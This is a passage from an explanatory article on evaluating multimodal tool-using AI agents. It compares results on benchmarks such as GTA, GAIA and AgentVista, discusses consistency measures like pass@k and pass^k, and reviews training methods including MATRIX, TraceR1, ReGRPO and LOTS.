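These figures may slightly understate how useful the tools are, because each problem had two chances to be solved without tools. The next table avoids this by comparing each agent only with its own tool-free version, on the problems where the agent called a tool.

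| Result | DeepEyesV2 (%) | Thyme (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3 | 71.3 |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| Right only with tools | 9.3 | 4.5 |
| Right only without tools | 9.4 | 4.0 |

The gains and losses almost cancel out. Some of both may be due to chance, since an agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next even if nothing has changed.

Tools seem to help in one case that the averages don't show. Of the mathematics problems where Thyme used code, it answered 22.0% correctly only with tools and 3.3% only without them. This result is uncertain because it comes from about 120 problems.

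Guo and colleagues also removed parts of DeepEyesV2's tool calls before it gave its final answer. With photographs, when they kept the code but deleted its result, the correctness of the agent's answer matched its normal run 90.0% of the time. When they kept the result but deleted the code, it matched 82.8% of the time, about the same as with no tools (82.9%). Writing the call apparently influenced DeepEyesV2's answers more than reading the result did.

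The researchers don't conclude that tools are useless. They studied two agents whose tools mostly process an image the model can already see. A search tool could make a larger difference because it can supply a fact the model has never seen.

To credit a tool with a correct answer, researchers need to know how the agent would have answered without it. The text-only models in the original GTA tests needed a tool to count the men. A current model may count them in the photo itself and remember that the card cost $599. If it calls all three tools and answers $1,797, its score doesn't show whether it needed any of them.

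Testing the model with one tool removed at a time would show whether its answer depends on each tool. Another test is to change a tool result, for example from three men to four, and check whether the total rises from $1,797 to $2,396. If it stays at $1,797, the agent isn't using the altered count. It may have noticed the error or already known the answer.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

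A single run also can't show whether an agent would solve the task again. Researchers measure this by repeating each task $k$ times. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once, and pass^k is the share that it solves every time. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chances are

$$\text{at least once: } 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad \text{every time: } p^k$$

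Suppose two agents both have an average accuracy of 50%. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails on the other half. Agent B has a 50% chance on every task. With three runs per task, their results would be very different:

| Agent | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) | Solved all three times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 87.5 | 12.5 |

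GTA's answer accuracy would be about the same for agents A and B. But users of agent A can learn which tasks it handles well, while users of agent B have to check every answer. Agent B would be the better choice if checking is easy, because users could run it several times and keep the correct answer.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency as part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project at Princeton University. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how the models choose words.

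Outcome consistency is the average of $(2p - 1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of successful runs on a task. A task contributes 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two.

An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent by this measure, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. With few runs, the expected score is also above zero even when results are as random as possible. Agent B's results are that random, but its expected score with five runs is 0.2, because some tasks will have the same outcome in four or all five runs by chance.

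Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. The newest ones didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order.

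The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* call the gap between pass@k and pass^k substantial for every model but give no figures. This fits Kraishan's finding that undisturbed runs of the same task often ended in different states.

Consistency is part of a broader reliability score, which also covers how well agents cope with changed conditions and predict their own success. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but the reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The GAIA result is more relevant to tasks like GTA's, because both benchmarks use open-ended questions that require several tools.

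Some of the other findings also bear on GTA:

- *Rewording the request.* Some models did much worse when the researchers rephrased the task without changing its meaning. GTA tests only one wording of each question.
- *Confidence.* The newest models' average confidence matched their accuracy better, but their ability to tell successes from failures hadn't improved on GAIA. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and solves 70% of them has the right average confidence, yet its ratings don't help users decide which answers to check.
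- *Errors in the benchmark.* Earlier research had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers. Measured accuracy rose significantly when Rabanser and colleagues left these tasks out. GTA has at least one faulty reference step, the search for the wrong graphics card, but its reference answer is right.

The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark and note that another could give different results. Turning off randomness may also have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

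The Tool Decathlon has 108 tasks, which involve 32 applications and take about 20 turns on average. The best model in the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a success rate of 38.6%. This can't come from a single run, because no whole number of successes out of 108 gives 38.6%. It matches 125 successes over three runs of all 108 tasks, but an average over several runs doesn't show whether the model succeeded at the same tasks each time.

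Those 125 successes could be spread across the tasks in very different ways. If they were concentrated on as few tasks as possible, Claude would have solved 42 tasks (39%) at least once and 41 (38%) every time. If it had the same chance on every task, it would on average solve about 77% at least once and 6% every time. Li and colleagues report significant differences between the two measures, so the successes were not concentrated on as few tasks as possible.

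## Results from 2024 to 2026 and what raised them

In the original 2024 tests on GTA, GPT-4 had the highest answer accuracy, 46.59%, followed by GPT-4o with 41.52%. Most other models scored below 25%. Later papers report much higher scores, some of them for small open models. Researchers changed the harness, the training, the available tools and the model between these results, often several at once, so a difference between two papers' scores rarely has a single cause.

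*Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5 at 60.9% on GTA. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so this score doesn't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. It would also be unsafe to estimate their scores by extending the trend from 46.59% to 60.9%, because the two results come from different setups.

### GPT-4o in two harnesses

*ReGRPO* lists two scores for GPT-4o: the 41.52% from 2024, and 57.05% for an agent built with software from the company Hugging Face. The two scores probably don't cover the same tasks, so the software may not account for the whole difference of 15.5 percentage points.

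The original score covers GTA's 156 factual questions and 16 open questions, but the newer tests seem to have left out the open ones. The newer score is exactly 89 out of 156, and the other Hugging Face agents in the comparison also have scores that match whole numbers out of 156.

This can explain only part of the difference. GPT-4o's original score corresponds to 71.4 points out of 172. Even if it earned nothing on the open questions, it answered at most 71 of the 156 factual questions correctly, or 45.5%. The Hugging Face agent answered at least 18 more correctly. If both tests marked factual answers by the same rules, at least 11.5 percentage points of the difference must have another cause.

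The call format is a plausible cause of the difference. The Hugging Face agents call tools by writing Python code, and 95% of GPT-4o's code ran without errors. In 2024, when GPT-4o had to write ReAct text, nearly all of its failed calls were format errors. The toolboxes may also differ. GPT-4o can accept images, so if the newer harness passed it the photographs, it could have answered some questions without a tool. The comparison suggests that the setup matters a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

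### Training on examples of tool use

Some of the largest gains come from training small open models to use tools. T3-Agent is an early example. Its developers generated tasks with images, ran real tools on them and trained existing models to imitate the successful traces, according to *ReGRPO*. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 42.31% with the Hugging Face software and 53.85% as T3-Agent. MiniCPM-V-8.5B rose from 33.97% to 52.56%.

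A model trained this way gets only successful traces, so it never learns what to do after a tool returns an empty or irrelevant result. This matters for tasks like the one about graphics cards, where GPT-3.5 stopped after getting a count of 0.

#### MATRIX: choosing between possible next steps

In *MATRIX*, Ashraf, Nawaz and colleagues (2025) train the same Qwen2-VL-7B model in two stages. For the first, GPT-4o mini wrote tasks, drafted their accompanying files, solved the tasks with real tools and filtered out faulty ones, which left 28,500 tasks. Qwen2-VL-7B learns to reproduce each thought and tool call in the solutions but not the final answer. This should make it rely on tool results instead of memorised facts.

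In the second stage, the model proposes several actions for the same step. The software runs all of them, and another language model, the judge, picks the best based on the results. A task with *m* steps and *n* proposals per step yields *m*(*n* − 1) pairs of a preferred and a rejected action. Training on 11,000 such pairs makes the preferred actions more likely. In the graphics card task, two proposals might be to count "men" and to count "NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4070 SUPER". The judge would get 3 for the first and 0 for the second, which makes the mistake much easier to spot than a single 0.

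The trained agent scored 65.38%. Without the checks on the training data, it scored 50.00%, so about two thirds of the gain disappeared. (The table describes this version as having no checks, while the text describes the removal of one of two, so it is unclear which version they tested.)

The reported GTA score of 65.38% may be slightly too high. Ashraf and colleagues tried three values for a setting that controls how often the model is updated while it explores, which gave 55.17%, 65.38% and 60.50%, and they apparently chose the best one using the test itself. They don't give a GTA score for imitation, the first stage, on its own. On another benchmark, Agent-X, adding the preference stage to imitation raised the score for reaching the goal from 0.31 to 0.39.

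#### TraceR1: planning ahead, then running the first step

Liang and colleagues' system, TraceR1, is based on Qwen3-VL-8B. In the first stage, the model predicts a series of future steps, and the training software compares them with a reference trace without running any tools. The reward is

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\left(\lambda_{\text{align}}\,\text{sim}(\hat{a}_t, a_t^*) - \lambda_{\text{rep}}\,\text{rep}(\hat{a}_{1:t})\right)$$

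Here $\hat{a}_t$ is the predicted action at step $t$ and $a_t^*$ is the reference action. The first term rewards a match and the second penalises repeated actions. Because the factor $\gamma$ is below 1, distant steps count less.

In the second stage, a tool runs the first predicted action, and the model receives a reward if the result matches the reference. The trained agent also plans several steps, carries out only the first, reads the result and plans again.

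TraceR1 scored 56.7% on GTA, averaged over three runs, compared with 49.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Without its second training stage, in which the model runs tools, it scored 50.2%. So 6.5 points of the 7.5-point gain depended on running tools during training, although Liang and colleagues present planning ahead as the main idea. They didn't test the second stage without the first, which trains planning, so planning may still have prepared the model for the second stage.

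The first stage might do little by itself because it checks only the type of each action, not its arguments. A model that calls the counting tool at the right point but with the wrong object to count, such as graphics cards, would get full credit for that step. In the second stage, the same call would return 0 instead of 3, and the model would get no reward.

#### ReGRPO: learning from deliberate mistakes

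*ReGRPO* directly trains a model to recover from failed steps. The researchers took correct steps from T3-Agent's training data and changed each one slightly, for example by shifting a box in an image or choosing the wrong tool. They ran the faulty steps to get real failures. For each failure, GPT-4o then wrote a diagnosis with the type of error, the evidence for it and a plan to fix it. The model being trained learns to write such a diagnosis and then the correct action.

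Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards for success and a small penalty for long diagnoses. The researchers also tested simpler versions:

| Training | GTA (%) | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful traces (T3-Agent) | 53.85 | 16.97 |
| Imitation of corrected mistakes | 58.59 | 19.03 |
| Successful traces, then reinforcement learning without diagnoses | 64.51 | 18.92 |
| Corrected mistakes, then reinforcement learning with free-form diagnoses | 65.34 | 21.38 |
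| Corrected mistakes, then reinforcement learning with structured diagnoses | 67.66 | 23.35 |

On GTA, reinforcement learning without diagnoses achieved 10.7 of the 13.8 points gained over T3-Agent. Structured diagnoses added 2.3 points over free-form ones, which is fewer than four questions out of 156 and could easily be chance. The diagnoses seem more useful on GAIA, where reinforcement learning without them gained only about 2 of the 6.4 points.

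In use, the agent writes a diagnosis when a tool reports an error or returns nothing, or when the model's confidence in its own call is below the average of its earlier calls in the same run. One example in the paper asks for the calories in a smoothie. The agent asks an image tool about the fruit and utensils on the table and gets a valid description of a chopping board and a banana. The model's confidence in that call is low, so the agent writes a diagnosis and asks about the smoothie instead.

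GPT-3.5's count of 0 would be a similar case, because a 0 is neither an error nor an empty result. The method would catch it only if the model had been unsure about its label. The threshold is also rather crude, because if confidence merely fluctuates from step to step, about half the later calls will fall below the average of the earlier ones even when nothing is wrong.

### Offering fewer tools

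The way to raise scores in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* leaves the model unchanged and removes tools that it doesn't need. Every tool description takes up space in the context and gives the model another chance to choose badly. The method, called LOTS, estimates how much each tool contributed to the agent's earlier answers:

$$I(s) = \mathcal{L}(y \mid h) - \mathcal{L}(y \mid h^{-s})$$

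Here $y$ is the agent's answer, $h$ is the context that led to it, and $h^{-s}$ is the same context without the results of tool $s$. $\mathcal{L}$ is the average log-probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens. If deleting the count of three men makes "$1,797" much less likely, the counting tool gets a high value. LOTS averages these values over requests of the same type and keeps only the highest-ranked tools for later requests.

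A tool can have a high value even when its output is wrong. If the counting tool had returned 4 and the agent had answered $2,396, the tool would still have ranked highly, because the answer depended on it. The researchers use correct answers only to choose how many tools to keep.

Seven models were tested on 112 GTA requests of three types. The table also shows their results with no tools and with tools selected by a standard text search (BM25) of the tool descriptions.

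| Model | No tools (%) | All tools (%) | Chosen by description (%) | Chosen by LOTS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.79 | 7.14 | 1.79 | 13.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.68 | 7.14 | 2.68 | 14.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.46 | 8.04 | 3.57 | 7.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.46 | 10.71 | 6.25 | 22.32 |
| Phi-4-14B | 4.46 | 11.61 | 2.68 | 16.07 |
| Gemma4-12B | 2.68 | 24.11 | 14.29 | 29.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.25 | 40.18 | 14.29 | 45.54 |

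LOTS helped six of the seven models. It raised Qwen3-8B's correct answers from 12 to 25. Only Qwen2.5-14B did worse, going from 9 correct answers to 8, a drop too small to be real evidence that fewer tools harmed it. Small gains are uncertain too, because each figure comes from one session per model.

A short list helps only if it contains the right tools. Choosing tools by description lowered every model's score and cut Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers by almost two thirds. For tasks that involve reading text in a picture and calculating with it, LOTS kept the text-reading tool and one calculation tool. A description search can miss this combination because a user's question may not contain any words about reading or calculating.

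This approach probably would not have helped the nine models in the graphics card task much, because they seem to have had only the three tools they needed.

The two strongest models owed most of their successes to tools. Qwen3.5-9B went from 7 correct answers without tools to 45 with all of them, and Gemma4-12B went from 3 to 27. Weaker models gained much less, and Qwen2.5-14B only went from 5 to 9. Unlike the two strongest models, Guo and colleagues' image-processing agents could solve most of the same problems without tools.

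### Newer models in the same setup

The same experiment is also the cleanest comparison of model generations, because all seven models used the same harness, requests and tools. With all tools available, Qwen2.5-7B from 2024 scored 7.14%, Qwen3-8B from 2025 scored 10.71% and Qwen3.5-9B from 2026 scored 40.18%. Size explains little of this, since Qwen2.5-14B is larger than all three and scored 8.04%. The gain from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B was larger than the gain from LOTS for any model.

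These scores are much lower than those reported elsewhere for similar models. Liang and colleagues, for instance, report 49.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The LOTS test used only three types of task and switched off the models' written reasoning, so the two results aren't comparable, even though both are called GTA accuracy.

Progress among the larger closed models looks much smaller on GTA, but not on GAIA:

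| Model or agent | GTA (%) | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 33.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.4 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 59.3 |
| TraceR1 (8 billion parameters) | 56.7 | 40.2 |
| MATRIX (7 billion) | 65.4 | 21.5 |
| ReGRPO (7 billion) | 67.7 | 23.4 |

GPT-5 scores 25.9 points higher than GPT-4o on GAIA but only 3.8 points higher on GTA. If the GTA scores cover 156 questions, 3.8 points is a difference of six questions. Two models with 7 billion parameters score higher than GPT-5 on GTA, although GPT-5 scores more than twice as high as either of them on GAIA. Liang and colleagues took most of their comparison scores from other reports, so the test conditions may have differed somewhat.

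These small models are probably not better agents than GPT-5 in general. They trained on traces with similar tools and short tasks, so they may have learned the conventions of this kind of test. GPT-5 had no trouble with the format, since 98.7% of its code ran without errors. Some of its failures could come from tools that misread a picture, web pages that have changed since 2024, or answers that the scoring program didn't recognise. Results for each question would help to settle this. If GPT-4o and GPT-5 fail on nearly the same questions, researchers should check those questions and their reference answers first.

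### Longer assignments in GTA-2

Wang, Liu and colleagues released GTA-2 in April 2026. Its longer assignments, called GTA-Workflow, end in a finished product, such as a data analysis, a plan or a marketing strategy. The assignments come from real tasks that people and software rewrote for the benchmark. Because they have no single right answer, the evaluation divides each goal into smaller goals and checks them separately.

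The best models completed 14.39% of the workflows. A model can score this low and still do much of the work. As a hypothetical example, if each workflow had 18 required goals and a model met each one independently 90% of the time, it would complete only about 15% of the workflows. The completion rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how useful the unfinished work was.

Wang and colleagues also report that current leading models score "below 50%" on the short tasks. This figure may come from new runs, because they had added newer models such as GPT-5 to their leaderboard two months earlier. But GPT-4 also scored below 50% in 2024, so we can't tell from this figure how well newer models do. If GPT-5 did score below 50% in GTA's own harness, the difference from 60.9% would be further evidence of how much the setup matters.

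Agents did better on workflows when they received feedback based on the smaller goals, but such feedback, like the hints in Tian and colleagues' test, is rarely available in normal use. Using a more advanced agent framework, such as Manus or OpenClaw, improved the results substantially. These products can differ from the standard setup in their tools and models as well as their harness, so the harness may not account for all of the improvement.

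The standard setup may also have been restrictive. In the example settings for GTA-Workflow, a small model from 2024 gets ten turns, the same limit as for the short tasks, and a context of 4,096 tokens. The instructions, tool descriptions and all results so far must fit in that context, which holds only a few thousand words. It is unclear whether the leading models were tested with similar limits, but if they were, many workflows would have been impossible for any model.

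### AgentVista: harder tasks with images, search and code

*AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 209 tasks much closer in subject to GTA's three-tool questions. In one task, the agent has to match a flooring style across several photographs, check which room it belongs in, find the product's details on the web, and calculate the cost from the room's size and the contents of a package. The agent can search for text or images, open web pages, and write code to edit images or calculate.

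The researchers started with more than 300,000 images and kept only tasks that passed several rounds of checks. Each task has one short answer, which GPT-4.1 compares with the tested model's response. Experts needed about 30 minutes per task. Agents could use up to 30 turns.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 27.27%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 24.40%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 17.70%. With 209 tasks, the margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro is about 6 points, so its lead over the two OpenAI models is uncertain. All of these models have since had successors, which these results don't cover.

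More tool calls didn't necessarily mean better results. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 6.7 turns per task, while GPT-5.1 averaged 17.1 and scored 22.97%. The model o4-mini did poorly with very short runs, averaging 1.9 turns and scoring 6.22%.

To find out which tools mattered, Su and colleagues tested two of the models with some of the tools removed:

| Available tools | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
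|---|---|---|
| All | 27.27 | 17.70 |
| Search and web pages only | 26.32 | 13.40 |
| Image editing only | 20.10 | 17.22 |
| None | 18.18 | 13.40 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 57 tasks with all tools and 38 without any. It solved those 38 even though the researchers had removed every task that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without tools, so a task that requires a tool for one model may not require it for the next. Search accounted for nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's gain from tools, but search alone did not change Claude Sonnet 4.5's total. Some of these differences are only one or two tasks.

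Gemini 3 Flash read the traces of failed runs from four models and assigned each run a cause. The most common cause for all four models was misidentifying something in the image. Agents often zoomed in on the right area but missed a blurry or subtle detail, and then searched for the wrong thing. False facts from the model itself came second. Calculation errors were a separate category and weren't among the top two causes. These results resemble the errors of the stronger models in TOBench but differ sharply from GTA's 2024 results, where many runs ended before the agent had any result to misinterpret.

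### Unreliable agents or poor measurements?

A lot of evidence suggests that the low scores on these benchmarks in 2024 were largely due to old models, weak harnesses and faulty scoring, rather than to agents being unreliable in general. GPT-4o answered at least 18 more factual questions correctly in another setup, a small model from 2026 solved more than five times as many requests as one of similar size from 2024, and removing unnecessary tools doubled the score of Qwen3-8B. A figure such as 41.52% applies to one combination of model and software at one time, so it is a poor guide to what a user should expect from an agent today.

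AgentVista gives better evidence of unreliability because its models are newer and its harness is less restrictive. Su and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash attempt every task 16 times. It solved 51.67% of the tasks at least once, but a randomly chosen attempt was right only 18.05% of the time. On the tasks it solved at least once, about one attempt in three was right. An old model or a weak harness can lower both figures, but a wrong reference answer can't easily explain why the same model succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next.

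Running an agent several times helps only if the correct answer can be recognised. When Su and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose the best of its own 16 attempts, accuracy rose from 21.05% for a single attempt to 30.62%. On another 21% of tasks, at least one attempt was correct, but the model chose a wrong one.
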